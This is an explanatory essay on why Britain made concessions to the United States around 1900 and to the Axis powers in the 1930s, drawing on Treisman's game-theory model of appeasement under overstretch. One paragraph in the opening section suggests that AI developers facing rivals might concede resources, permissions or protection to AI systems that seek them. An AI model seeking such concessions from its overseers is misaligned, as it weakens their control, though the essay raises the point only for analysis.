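# How competing threats led Britain to make concessions, around 1900 and in the 1930s, and what that suggests about AI

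## What are accommodation and overstretch, and what were Britain's two cases?

Between 1895 and 1903 Britain, which then ruled the largest empire in the world, gave way to the United States in a series of disputes in the Americas. In the 1930s it made concessions to Germany, Italy and Japan. Scholars often treat the American case as the model of a leading power making room for a rising one without a war, while the concessions to Germany ended in the Second World War and turned "appeasement" into a term of abuse. In both periods, British ministers worried that more than one power was threatening them and that they had more to defend than their ships, soldiers and money could cover at one time.

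### Accommodation and appeasement

Accommodation means meeting some of another power's demands in order to avoid conflict with it. The political scientist T.V. Paul uses the word more broadly in *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics*. For him, established and rising powers adapt to each other, hostility between them ends or falls sharply, and the rising power gains the standing of a great power, often with a region where the others accept its lead. His key example is Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900. However, Paul (2017), in *Global Peaceful Change and Accommodation of Rising Powers*, reports Ali Zeren and John Hall's view that the Americans pushed their way into the British order. Even so, Britain's response was accommodation in the simpler sense, because it met many of the American demands.

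Appeasement means making one-sided concessions to a challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying war. Most people now hear the word as an accusation, but that sense is fairly recent. In *A Time to Appease*, the historian Paul Kennedy traces the word to the French *apaisement*, the satisfying of hunger or thirst, and notes that in 1919, when Britain was strong, Prime Minister David Lloyd George used it approvingly to describe his aims in Europe. Dictionaries began defining it as craven surrender to threats only after 1945, according to Kennedy (1976), *The tradition of appeasement in British foreign policy 1865–1939*. Anyone who reads that definition back into 1938 assumes from the start that the policy was foolish.

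Kennedy and the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who have done the most to connect the British cases, define appeasement differently. In *Reading History*, Kennedy describes it as originally a policy of satisfying grievances through rational negotiation and compromise. Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* defines it as making unilateral concessions to a challenger, or a potential one, in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. Under this definition, the two sides need not negotiate, the challenger need not offer anything in return, and its grievance need not have merit.

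Britain's 1904 agreement with France shows how the two definitions differ. France accepted Britain's position in Egypt, and Britain accepted France's claims in Morocco. This is appeasement in the older, respectable sense that Kennedy uses, but not by Treisman's definition, because both sides gave something up. Treisman also argues that Kennedy's definition makes the policy too easy to defend, since few people object to settling quarrels by reason. He wants to defend a more controversial claim, that giving a challenger something for nothing can be a sensible way to survive. He does agree that British policy fits both definitions. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, by Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, is closer to Treisman. It describes appeasement as sustained, asymmetrical concessions meant to avoid war "at least in the short term", which covers a government that expects to fight eventually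 and concedes to gain time.

Paul draws the line elsewhere. He writes that appeasement usually happens when the country making demands does not stop where it is supposed to, and that Britain would have put up with Hitler's move on Czechoslovakia had he stopped there. But under this definition, a government cannot know when it concedes which of the two policies it is following, because that depends on what the other side does next. A definition based only on what a state gives and what it hopes for avoids this problem. It also lets us use the same word for the 1890s and the 1930s and then ask why the results differed. Treisman takes this approach, and he calls the concessions to the United States the most striking case of British appeasement.

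### Overstretch and competing threats

Overstretch means having more commitments than the available forces and money can defend at once. Kennedy made the idea famous in 1987 by warning Americans that their country's interests and obligations had grown far larger than its power to defend them all simultaneously (quoted in History News Network). Word Spy's dictionary entry for *imperial overstretch* includes a passage in which he compares the American burden with that of Spain around 1600 and the British Empire around 1900.

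The word "simultaneously" matters because a state can be stronger than each of its rivals and still be overstretched. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, who hoped to profit from a war between Britain and the United States, could not understand why the British kept yielding to the Americans. According to Kennedy, most naval observers thought the Royal Navy could easily have beaten the young American fleet. But ministers in London were also considering the ships' other duties.

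Threats from several powers compete when a country must meet them with the same limited forces. A battleship in the Caribbean cannot defend the Channel, and a regiment in South Africa cannot guard the Indian frontier. Threats that call for different forces, such as an army for one and a fleet for another, compete less directly, though the same taxpayers pay for both.

Critics of appeasement argue that giving way damages a state's reputation for resolve, meaning what others believe about its willingness to fight. Treisman answers that fighting one challenger can use up the strength needed to hold off the next.

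### What Britain had to defend

Britain depended on trade by sea. On the eve of the First World War, the British Isles produced about a fifth of the wheat they needed, two-fifths of the butter and cheese, and no sugar. The rest was imported, so an enemy who closed the sea routes could starve the country without invading. The historian Donald Read quotes the statistician Sir Robert Giffen, who in 1901 called the empire's condition without command of the sea "hardly conceivable". Without it, Giffen expected a blockade of Britain and the ruin of its foreign commerce, and he did not think Britain could keep India or any other dependency by force.

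The article *British Empire* in the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* put the empire's area at about 12 million square miles, nearly a quarter of the earth's land. Roughly 396 million people lived in the empire in the first decade of the twentieth century, only about 45 million of them in the United Kingdom. India was by far the most populous possession. Russia was expanding through Central Asia towards India's mountain frontier, and the shortest sea route from Britain to India ran past Gibraltar and Malta and through the Suez Canal in Egypt. Beyond India, the empire included Singapore, Hong Kong, Australia and New Zealand. In the west, Canada shared a very long border with the United States, and Britain also held colonies in the Caribbean and on the South American mainland.

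The navy held the empire together. It protected the trade routes and the resupply of the colonies, according to King's College London's *The British Empire*, while British administrators often relied on powerful local allies, notably in India. From 1889 the government followed the two-power standard, the rule that the British battle fleet should at least match the next two navies combined. Britain could still afford this in 1900, when it spent £29.2 million on its navy, against £14.6 million for France and £8.4 million for Russia, the two rivals it had most in mind. But its naval spending had nearly tripled from £10.2 million in 1880, while the industrial lead that paid for it had shrunk. Over those twenty years Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 22.9 to 18.5 per cent, and Germany's rose from 8.5 to 14.8.

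Britain had a small army and, unlike the continental powers, no conscription. On 1 October 1899 the regular army had about 228,000 men, excluding the Indian and colonial regiments. About 108,000 were at home, 68,000 in India and 22,000 in South Africa. The rest were in small garrisons, including 3,700 men in Egypt, 1,700 in Hong Kong and China, and 1,600 in Canada. The Indian Army had about 173,000 more men, but the Prime Minister had announced in July that Britain would send only white soldiers to the coming war in South Africa. The War Office based its planning on an 1888 memorandum, which provided for about 82,000 men to fight overseas and described even that number as highly unlikely to be needed. The war in South Africa eventually took about 300,000.

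So ministers had to choose where to intervene. Treisman quotes Lord Rosebery, Prime Minister until June 1895, as saying that without strict limits on intervention Britain would always be "simultaneously engaged in some forty wars".

Britain's position had not changed much by the 1930s, except that it had taken on former German and Ottoman territories after the First World War and bombers could now reach London. By then the heads of the navy, army and air force, known as the Chiefs of Staff, jointly advised the Cabinet on what the forces could do. They also had to take account of revolt inside the empire. Lord Lothian, a British politician, believed that the Indian nationalist leader Jawaharlal Nehru was waiting for the next world war so that he could start a revolution.

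### The first case, 1895 to 1907

By 1894 the main European powers had formed two blocs: France with Russia; and Germany with Austria-Hungary and Italy. Britain belonged to neither. *Our Brothers Across the Ocean?* (Adams, 2002), a study of British diplomacy towards the United States, describes a growing fear in these years that Britain no longer had the resources to protect its empire adequately.

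- **20 July 1895:** Richard Olney, the American Secretary of State, presses Britain to accept arbitration of the border between Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana.
- **17 December 1895:** President Grover Cleveland sends Congress a message that hints at war, and Britain soon accepts arbitration.
- **Autumn 1898:** British and French expeditions meet at Fashoda in the Sudan, the Royal Navy mobilises, and France backs down.
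- **3 October 1899:** The arbitrators award most of the disputed land to British Guiana.
- **11 October 1899:** War begins between Britain and the two Boer republics in South Africa.
- **June 1900:** The great powers intervene against the Boxer uprising in China, where Britain fears a Russian land grab.
- **November 1901:** Britain gives up its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America.
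- **January 1902:** Britain signs an alliance with Japan.
- **October 1903:** The British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border sides with the Americans against Canada.
- **8 April 1904:** Britain and France settle their colonial quarrels.
- **August 1907:** Britain and Russia settle theirs in Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet.

When the Venezuelan crisis broke in 1895, Britain worried most about France and Russia. By January 1907, the Foreign Office official Sir Eyre Crowe (1907) was warning the Foreign Secretary about Germany in his *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany*. He attributed Britain's agreement with France to an earnest wish in both countries to end their perpetual friction. According to Adams, friendlier relations with the United States had allowed Britain by 1905 to abandon its defences in the Western Hemisphere and send the forces to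 places where they were needed more.

### The second case, 1931 to 1939

When Kennedy wrote in 1976, most accounts of appeasement began with the Munich crisis of 1938, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 or Japan's aggression in 1931. Some went back to the peace settlement of 1919 or the outbreak of war in 1914, but hardly anyone looked earlier. Kennedy argued that appeasement had been a British habit since 1865, which makes Britain's concessions to the United States and to Germany part of the same story. These are the events of the later case.

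- **September 1931:** The Japanese army begins its seizure of Manchuria, in north-eastern China.
- **January 1933:** Adolf Hitler becomes Chancellor of Germany.
- **1934:** Neville Chamberlain, then in charge of the Treasury, proposes spending less on imperial defence and more on an air force to deter Germany.
- **June 1935:** Britain agrees to let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent of the size of its own.
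- **October 1935:** Italy invades Ethiopia.
- **December 1935:** The Foreign Secretary, Samuel Hoare, resigns after the press exposes a secret plan to give Italy a large part of Ethiopia.
- **March 1936:** German troops enter the Rhineland, which treaties had closed to them.
- **July 1937:** Japan begins a full-scale war in China.
- **December 1937:** The Chiefs of Staff warn that they cannot foresee being able to defend Britain's interests against "Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time".
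- **March 1938:** Germany annexes Austria.
- **September 1938:** At Munich, Britain and France agree that Germany may take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia.
- **15 March 1939:** German troops occupy Prague.
- **31 March 1939:** Britain promises to support Poland if Germany attacks it.
- **3 September 1939:** Britain declares war on Germany, two days after the invasion of Poland.

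### The question

Did trouble with some powers make it sensible for Britain to give way to others, and did similar trouble also lead it to give way where it should have refused? The answers depend largely on whether Britain lost little by a given concession compared with resisting, counting what it gave up, the later demands that followed and the power it handed over.

The timing alone doesn't show whether competing threats caused the concessions, because other causes were at work in both periods. Around 1900 several leading ministers saw war with the Americans as close to civil war. Arthur Balfour said so in public at the height of the Venezuelan crisis, and the Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain (Neville's father), spoke of an "Anglo-Saxon Alliance". Britain also stood to lose its enormous transatlantic trade. In the 1930s ministers disagreed about what Hitler wanted, and Paul stresses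 how hard Neville Chamberlain found it to persuade the public that a war was necessary. Competing threats explain a concession only to the extent that, without them, Britain would have refused it or held out for better terms.

People who study advanced AI ask about this history because the companies and governments that build AI may also face several dangers at once, from rivals who could overtake them and from AI systems whose aims they do not fully control. Fear of a rival might make them more willing to grant an AI system the resources, permissions or protection it seeks. Britain made concessions under similar pressure around 1900 and in the 1930s.

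## Why can a threat from one side make it sensible to give way on another?

The fear that giving way will damage a state's reputation for resolve is centuries old. In a passage of the *Discourses* that Treisman quotes, Machiavelli warned that people who see a ruler yield to a threat will try to extort more from him, while his own supporters will cool towards him because they think him weak. American presidents used the same reasoning after 1945 to justify using force in distant countries, starting with Korea.

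Game theorists found this reasoning surprisingly hard to derive from the choices of rational players, though it sounds obvious. They managed it in 1982, with models in which the defender can fight as often as it likes without getting weaker, an assumption Treisman drops.

### The case for fighting early

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town a competitor is thinking of opening a shop. The competitors decide one after another, and each can see how the store treated the earlier ones. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war, which leaves both worse off than sharing would. Most people would expect the store to fight the early entrants to frighten off the rest.

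Selten found that the store would not fight early entrants to deter later ones if all the players were rational and perfectly informed. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, explain why by starting with the last of the twenty towns. The store has no later competitors to deter there, so it will share the market, and the last competitor knows this and will enter whatever happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore can't affect the twentieth, so the store will share in the nineteenth as well. The same reasoning works all the way back to the first town. Even if the store had fought every entrant so far, the next one would still expect it to share.

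This conclusion holds only if everyone is certain what the store wants, and certain that everyone else is certain too. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) introduces a small chance that the store actually likes price wars. In the paper's example, a competitor gains as much from a shared market as it loses in a price war, and it initially puts that chance at one in ten. Competitors then stay out as long as four or more towns remain, so in Selten's story the first seventeen would never enter. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps competitors out while more than ten towns remain.

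Such a small suspicion matters so much because an ordinary store has good reason to imitate a tough one. If it shares the market even once, everybody learns that it isn't tough, and every later competitor comes in. So it would fight an early entrant at a loss. Early competitors know this and stay away, so it rarely has to fight. Milgrom and Roberts reach the same result with a store that definitely loses money by fighting, but that entrants suspect may follow a rule of always fighting. They point to shipping lines that sent out "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers in the early twentieth century.

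Kreps and Wilson include international diplomacy among the settings where reputation works like this. A government that took their result as advice would fight its first challenger even over something small, because all its other rivals would learn from a single concession that they could safely challenge it too.

### Treisman's model

Machiavelli wrote that his warning against giving way applies to a ruler with only one enemy, and that a ruler with several does better to hand some of his possessions to one of them. According to Thucydides, Pericles similarly told the Athenians to abandon their farmland to the Spartans without a battle, because their subject cities would revolt as soon as Athens had too few troops to send against them.

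Treisman turns this idea into a model with one defender and two challengers. The defender could be an empire facing two rising powers, or a federal government facing two regions that don't want to pay their taxes. The challengers move in turn, once each. A challenger accepts or refuses the defender's demand. If it refuses, the defender fights or gives way. The outcome depends on four quantities.

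- t is the stake: what a challenger hands over if it accepts the demand, and keeps if the defender gives way.
- k is the cost of a fight, which both sides pay whoever wins.
- p is the probability, as the challengers see it at the start, that the defender is strong. A strong defender that fights takes the stake by force, and a weak one gets nothing. Only the defender knows which it is.
- α is a number greater than 1 that measures how much one fight weakens the defender. A strong defender that has already fought the first challenger can take only t/α from the second.

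Treisman then looks for equilibria, meaning combinations of choices and beliefs in which no player would do better by acting differently and the beliefs fit what the players do.

Suppose to begin with that fighting does not weaken the defender. When the second challenger refuses, a weak defender gives way, because fighting would cost k and win nothing, and there is no one left to impress. A strong defender fights if t is greater than k. The second challenger can therefore accept and lose t, or refuse and take a gamble. With probability p it meets a strong defender and loses t + k, and otherwise it loses nothing. It accepts if p(t + k) is at least t, which rearranges to t ≤ kp/(1−p). So fighting the first challenger can deter the second if

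k ≤ t ≤ kp/(1−p).

If the stake is below k, even a strong defender wouldn't fight, and the challengers know it. If the stake is above kp/(1−p), the second challenger has so much to gain that it would rather take the chance that the defender is weak. Between the two limits, a weak defender that fights the first challenger loses k but then gains the stake, t, from the second, which accepts for fear that the defender is strong. The first challenger can foresee this, so it accepts as well. With k = 1 and p = 0.8, this deterrence works for stakes from 1 to 4. Above 4, a weak defender can bluff only some of the time; at a stake of 8, it would fight the first challenger half the time.

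### When fighting the first challenger invites the second

Now let the first fight weaken the defender. In a second fight, a strong defender would gain only t/α and still pay k, so it fights again only if t is at least αk. The second challenger also has less to fear, because a strong but tired defender takes only t/α from it. It accepts the demand if p(t/α + k) is at least t. Fighting the first challenger now deters the second only if

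αk ≤ t ≤ αkp/(α−p).

The lower limit rises because a tired defender needs a larger prize to make a second fight worthwhile, and the upper limit falls because the second challenger is more tempted to refuse. With k = 1 and p = 0.8 as before, an α of 1.5 means that a strong defender takes only two-thirds as much in a second fight. The range of stakes, previously 1 to 4, then narrows to between 1.5 and about 1.71. If α is 2, the lower limit is 2 and the upper one is about 1.33, so no stake satisfies both. In general, no such equilibrium exists once α is greater than 2p. So if the first fight halves what the defender can win in the second, this kind of deterrence is impossible, however good the defender's reputation.

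Treisman finds that partial deterrence may still be possible beyond this range, for stakes up to αk/(α−1), if a weak defender bluffs by fighting only some of the time. This limit is 3 when α is 1.5. When α is 2, only a stake of exactly 2 qualifies.

The other policy is to give way to the first challenger and save the strength for the second. The second challenger then faces a fresh defender, so it accepts for the same stakes as in the version without weakening, from k up to kp/(1−p). But a strong defender must also prefer this policy to fighting. If it gives way to the first challenger, it loses that stake and collects t from the second without a fight. If it fights both, it gets t − k and then t/α − k. Giving way is at least as good when t is no more than 2αk. So conceding to the first challenger can deter the second if

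k ≤ t ≤ min[2αk, kp/(1−p)],

where "min" means the smaller of the two. Above 2αk the stakes are high enough that a strong defender would rather fight both challengers than let the first one off. With k = 1 and p = 0.8, conceding works for stakes from 1 to 3 when α is 1.5, and from 1 to 4 when α is 2.

Suppose α = 1.5 and the stake in each dispute is 1.2. If a strong defender fights the first challenger, it gains 0.2. It could then take only 0.8 from the second challenger at a cost of 1, so it won't fight again. The second challenger knows this and refuses its demand, which leaves the defender with 0.2. If the defender concedes to the first challenger instead, it hasn't been weakened, and fighting the second would be worthwhile. The second challenger therefore accepts the demand, and the defender gets 1.2.

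If the stake is 2.5, a tired but strong defender would fight again, but its threat is too weak to make the second challenger accept. Even if the challenger still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the defender is strong, it would lose about 2.13 on average by refusing and 2.5 by accepting, so it refuses. Against a fresh defender, it would lose 2.8 on average by refusing, so it accepts.

This argument assumes that the defender looks more likely strong than weak from the start. If p is below one half, kp/(1−p) is less than k and conceding doesn't work at any stake. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a tiny suspicion of toughness is enough because the store still has many competitors to deter, but here there are only two challengers. Treisman thinks states often meet this condition, since most people expect a state to respond with force if someone invades its territory.

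### Why a concession need not look like weakness

In the chain-store models, a tough store always fights, so a concession reveals that the store is weak. In Treisman's appeasement equilibrium, strong and weak defenders both concede to the first challenger, because even a strong one is better off saving its strength for later ones. An observer therefore learns nothing from the concession and still believes the defender is strong with probability p. A concession is evidence of weakness only if a strong government would have fought in the same place.

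Treisman applies this to politicians' arguments. Margaret Thatcher thought that failing to defend the Falkland Islands might prompt similar challenges in Gibraltar and Belize. He finds this reasonable, because the stakes in all three places were probably similar. If the stakes in Nicaragua were low, he is not convinced by Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility would collapse worldwide unless the United States defeated the Sandinistas there. He also argues that the more the war in Vietnam cost, the less the United States would have revealed by leaving, since almost any rational government would have left.

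Real observers do not always reason this way. In 1996 Osama bin Laden called the American withdrawal from Beirut in the 1980s a sign of softness, and Treisman accepts that other terrorist groups might have taken heart from it. But Soviet leaders did not draw that conclusion. Treisman cites a 1997 assessment by the political scientist Paul Huth that scholars have found only sketchy evidence that states get a reputation for being irresolute when they fail to fight. Treisman's model also has just two types of defender. If resolve came in many degrees, he notes, a concession would slightly hurt a government's reputation by showing that it was not among the few most eager to fight.

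A more serious difficulty is that, in Treisman's main result, strong defenders concede to the first challenger because others would believe that any defender who fights must be weak. Twenty-two years earlier, Kreps and Wilson had described an equilibrium that depends on beliefs of this kind and called it "not very sensible". A strong defender seems at least as likely as a weak one to fight when nobody expects it, so a fight should not make anyone think the defender is weaker.

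In response, Treisman assumes in an appendix that everyone instead believes a defender who fights is strong. He describes the resulting conditions as "not so different", but how different they are depends on α. The table shows the stakes at which conceding to the first challenger can deter the second, for k = 1 and p = 0.8. In the column for α = 1, fighting does not weaken the defender.

| What the second challenger believes about a defender that fought the first | α = 1 | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
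|---|---|---|---|
| It is weak | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| It is strong with probability 0.8, as before | only 1 | 1 to 1.5, and about 1.71 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| It is strong | only 1 | 1 to 1.5, and exactly 3 | 1 to 4 |

If fighting makes a defender look weak, conceding can be an equilibrium even when fighting doesn't weaken the defender, as in the top row, where α = 1. Treisman writes that without a limit on resources there is no appeasement equilibrium except when t equals k, but that is true only if a fight does not damage the defender's reputation. The bottom two rows are therefore a better test of his argument. When α is 1.5, three-quarters of the range of stakes for which conceding is an equilibrium disappears if everyone takes a fighter to be strong, because for stakes between 1.5 and 3 a strong defender could still fight the first challenger and scare off the second. When α is 2,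 taking a fighter to be strong doesn't change the range. Treisman's case for conceding is strongest when one fight would leave the defender much weaker for the next. It is also strong for small stakes, where a weakened defender wouldn't find a second fight worthwhile.

Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, gives another reason, unrelated to saving strength, why yielding on one matter can make a threat about another more believable. He models two states that disagree about two issues at once. In his example, the threatened state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its opponent would fight over any given issue. If the opponent admits that it wouldn't fight over one, the threatened state becomes certain that the opponent would fight over the other, and concedes that issue.

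When a state admits that it cares about only one of two issues, the admission is believable because exaggerating is risky. The state is sure to get its way on that issue if it is honest. If it claimed to care about both, it would get its way on both 64 per cent of the time and end up at war the other 36 per cent. Trager mentions that President Kennedy told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at their 1961 meeting in Vienna, "We are not now talking about Laos". Kennedy wanted to convince him that the United States would not give way over Berlin.

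### Why a more warlike second challenger can favour conceding

In one version of the model, Treisman finds that a government expecting a warlike challenger later, meaning one that loses little by fighting, should be less ready to fight its first challenger, even though fighting might show its resolve. In this version, each player has its own cost of fighting, and the defender chooses how much to demand of each challenger, up to some maximum.

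If p stays at 0.8 and α at 1.5, a fight costs the defender 1, and the largest possible demand is 2, then the outcome depends on how much a fight would cost the second challenger. If that cost is 1, either fighting or appeasing the first challenger can be an equilibrium. If it is 0.5, only appeasing can, because a challenger that loses little by fighting will take on a defender weakened by an earlier fight, so the defender needs all its strength to deter it. If it is 0.2, neither fighting nor appeasing the first challenger deters the second.

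In this version the defender can also ask for less before anyone refuses. Treisman calls this anticipatory appeasement, a term he adapts from social psychology. He proves that the less a challenger loses by fighting, the less the defender can demand of it without provoking a refusal. This is true even when the defender would fight any early challenge to protect its reputation.

Treisman cites Spain under Philip IV as a government that made the opposite choice. Early in the seventeenth century the Duke of Lerma, who ran Spanish policy, had made peace with England, signed a truce with the Dutch rebels and arranged a marriage alliance with France. But after 1618 his successors put the monarchy's prestige first. In 1625 the president of the Council of Finance said that the lack of money was serious but that preserving reputation mattered more.

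Spain fought in Bohemia, and then over the succession to the Italian duchy of Mantua. The Italian campaigns took money from its army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks. In 1628 they captured the Spanish treasure fleet, and in 1630 they occupied Pernambuco in Brazil. By 1640 Spain could not even prevent a revolt in Catalonia. Treisman acknowledges that droughts, plagues and economic depression also weakened Spain, so its wars explain only part of its decline. But the Dutch reaction fits his model far better than the chain-store models, in which Spain's repeated displays of resolve should have made the Dutch more cautious.

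### What the model leaves out

The challengers in Treisman's model come one at a time, in a fixed order, and never return. A government therefore cannot use the model to choose which of several rivals to appease, only to decide whether to appease the one it currently faces. The challengers also cannot attack together, although the Chiefs of Staff warned of that danger in 1937.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that the first challenger takes the stake and drops out, so the concession never makes that challenger more dangerous. Gaining a fortress, a fleet or a region full of arms factories would make it more dangerous. Treisman does consider wars that leave the winner stronger, for example because it captures raw materials or industry. Appeasement then makes no sense in his model, because the defender would always rather fight. He thinks such wars are exceptions, since governments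 usually try to avoid fighting. His argument also depends on fights causing heavy losses, because a defender that lost little in each war could fight many without losing credibility.

Zagare (2023), a political scientist who studies deterrence, doubts that two separate disputes need a new theory. He argues that if two challengers act independently, a defender that meets the conditions for deterring the more difficult one has also met those for deterring the other. That holds if the defender's strength in one dispute does not depend on the other. In Treisman's model the disputes are linked, because carrying out a threat against one challenger can invite the other to attack, which makes the threat less believable.

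In *Two Against One*, Zagare (2024) analyses a case in which a secondary challenger waits to see what the defender and the main challenger do before it moves. He distinguishes four types of defender and three types of each challenger, 36 combinations in all, and finds that the results depend heavily on the combination. That makes it risky to base a general rule on any single arrangement of players, including Treisman's.

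Treisman's argument can cover a challenger that keeps coming back, if each new round looks like the last. Even if the challenger's long-term aims are unlimited, conceding may be worthwhile as long as it asks for only a limited amount each time. The concession postpones the fight, but in the meantime the defender still has the strength to deter others, so it may survive longer. Treisman agrees with everyone else that giving in is never rational when the challenger wants to destroy the defender in one go. Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, instead model attacks that evolve over time, which the defender can punish or appease. They treat appeasement as not responding to an attack, which is the less costly choice.

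Treisman also assumes that the defender knows what its challengers want. He contrasts this with a 1996 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which a declining state faces a single rival whose aims it can't be sure of. The state would do best to fight immediately if those aims are unlimited, but would rather concede if they are limited. So it concedes for a while to find out, and loses some of its military advantage while it waits. A government could face several challengers and also be unsure what they want, which would give it two separate reasons to concede.

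For some stakes, Treisman's model allows both fighting and conceding. With k = 1, p = 0.8, α = 1.5 and a stake of 1.6, either response to the first challenger can deter the second. The outcome depends on what the players expect of one another, and Treisman accepts that game theory explains little about where these expectations come from. He also acknowledges that most behaviour could be made to fit one equilibrium or another, so a government's decision to concede does not by itself confirm his theory. To check whether the theory explains a particular concession, a historian would need evidence of what ministers believed about their own forces, their other rivals, and what those rivals would conclude from the concession. For the same reason, Treisman presents his British and Spanish cases as illustrations, not tests.

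## What did Britain give up to the United States between 1895 and 1906?

In Treisman's model, the only loss from a concession is the stake, and the defender bears it. When Britain made concessions to the United States, others often bore the loss. Britain and the United States settled disputes over land that Venezuela and Canada claimed. Britain itself mostly gave up treaty rights and the means to fight in the Americas.

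### The Venezuelan boundary, 1895 to 1899

Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana had long disagreed about their border, and by 1895 Venezuela and Britain had suspended diplomatic relations. On 20 July 1895 Richard Olney, the American Secretary of State, sent his ambassador in London a note for the British government, demanding that it let arbitrators decide the border. He based the demand on the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of opposing European interference in the Americas, and took the doctrine further than anyone had before. Teaching American History's *The Olney Corollary* quotes his claim that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". He added that a permanent union between a European state and an American one was unnatural, which seemed to question Britain's right to Canada.

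Britain therefore wanted to protect both the land, some of which its colonists had already settled, and its standing as a power in the Americas. That standing would suffer if it let Washington decide how to settle Britain's quarrel with a third country.

Lord Salisbury, who was both Prime Minister and Foreign Secretary, took more than four months to reply. He rejected Olney's use of the Monroe Doctrine in one despatch. In a second, *Lord Salisbury to Sir Julian Pauncefote*, he set out to correct Olney's account of the border. President Grover Cleveland then went to Congress on 17 December. According to *Threatened War with England*, a Press Association cable report from that week, he said the United States would have to fix the boundary itself. He asked Congress to pay for a commission to find the true line, and said the country should then resist any British aggression on land that proved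 to be Venezuelan.

Salisbury gave way within weeks and helped the inquiry that Cleveland had announced as a threat. *Guyana's Western Border*, Guyana News' collection of documents on the dispute, includes an American telegram of 9 February 1896 reporting that he had readily offered Washington any information he held about the boundary.

Olney and Sir Julian Pauncefote, the British ambassador, then agreed the rules for an arbitration. Under the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, if one side's citizens were found to be living on the other side's land, the arbitrators had to give that occupation whatever weight reason, justice and the circumstances required. This helped protect Britain's interests, because the arbitrators would have to consider settlement from British Guiana even on land they found to be Venezuelan.

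The tribunal met in Paris and gave its decision on 3 October 1899. Britain received nine-tenths of the disputed territory, according to the encyclopedia article *Olney Corollary*. A Venezuelan envoy signed the treaty that set up the tribunal, but Olney and Pauncefote had already agreed its rules, so the article's claim that nobody consulted Venezuela is only a little too strong. The governor of British Guiana reported universal satisfaction in the colony.

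Britain had given up its refusal to arbitrate and had accepted in practice that the United States could speak for a Latin American republic. It lost very little land, but Salisbury could not have known that in 1896. He took a real risk with territory, though the rule on settlers reduced that risk.

### The Central American canal, 1898 to 1901

In the Clayton–Bulwer Treaty of 1850, Britain and the United States agreed to co-operate in building any ship canal across Central America. Neither would fortify it or dominate any part of the region, and the ships of both could use it even if the two countries were at war. The treaty hardly mattered until the war with Spain in 1898, when the American warship *Oregon* took two months to sail from San Francisco round South America to the Caribbean. Americans began to call for a canal of their own, and their government asked Britain to release it from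 the treaty.

British departments disagreed about whether a canal would help or harm the country. The Board of Trade expected it to benefit British shipping. The Admiralty feared that a stronger American navy would reduce Britain's lead at sea, and it told the Foreign Office that building the canal was "not really in the interests of Great Britain". Britain's Caribbean colonies were also increasingly selling to the United States, which took 64 per cent of Jamaica's exports by 1900.

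Canada's government wanted Britain to negotiate about the canal only alongside talks on the Alaskan border, on which the Americans were refusing to compromise. British ministers declined to link the two, although the United States badly wanted a canal agreement and Britain could have used that to help Canada. In January 1900 Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, told Lord Minto, the Governor-General of Canada, that the British public thought the American request legitimate. Salisbury told Queen Victoria that if Britain refused, the Americans might abandon the 1850 treaty altogether.

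Pauncefote and John Hay, now Secretary of State, signed a new treaty in February 1900. It allowed the United States to build and run the canal alone but required it to stay open to every nation's merchant ships and warships in war and peace. Adams stresses that Britain had therefore conceded the main point nine months before Lord Lansdowne became Foreign Secretary in November.

The neutrality rules were very unpopular in the United States, and 1900 was an election year. In December the Senate approved the treaty with three changes. It declared the 1850 treaty void, deleted an article inviting other countries to join the new one, and added a clause, proposed by Senator Cushman Davis, that allowed the United States to take whatever measures it needed for its own defence, regardless of the neutrality rules.

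#### Lansdowne's refusal

Pauncefote advised London to accept the amended treaty, arguing that the Davis clause would probably make no practical difference. Lansdowne warned the Cabinet that if Britain refused, Congress would probably pass a bill that virtually cancelled the 1850 treaty. Even so, he and Salisbury persuaded their colleagues to refuse and to rely on the old treaty until the Americans broke it.

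Lansdowne objected mainly to how the Senate had acted. He told Pauncefote that he was not sure the changes would harm British interests, but that Britain would suffer morally if it agreed to them. The Senate had sent no explanation and no offer to negotiate. In a private letter he complained that the amendments had been "thrown down upon the floor" for Britain to pick up and swallow. In 1912 he said he had refused on principle, because he thought one party to a treaty should not cancel it without first asking for the other's views.

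His one complaint about the content was that, once the Senate had deleted the article about other countries, they would have no obligation to respect the canal's neutrality, while Britain would still have promised to do so. In a war, the United States and any other power would be free to interfere with the canal, but Britain would not. Joseph Choate, the American ambassador in London, replied that this was of little practical importance. Adams agrees, because the United States was very unlikely to let any other country interfere there.

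Lansdowne refused politely and invited further talks. Pauncefote feared that a refusal while Congress was in session would provoke the Senate into cancelling the 1850 treaty immediately, so he waited until Congress had adjourned before handing Lansdowne's despatch to Hay on 7 March 1901. A week later Arthur Balfour told the House of Commons that the government would consider any American proposals in a friendly way, and before the end of the month Hay returned to Pauncefote to seek a new agreement.

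It also helped Lansdowne that Hay, the Secretary of State, disliked the Senate's changes and had privately said so. Defying the Senate alone was less dangerous than defying a united government, and Adams thinks Lansdowne would probably have acted very differently if the American government had wholeheartedly supported the changes.

The Spectator (1901) did not think the refusal worthwhile. It accepted that Lansdowne had won the argument, but said he should have asked what Britain needed from the canal. It thought that British trade would gain if the Americans built and held the canal, and that whoever commanded the sea would control it in a war, whatever forts stood on its banks.

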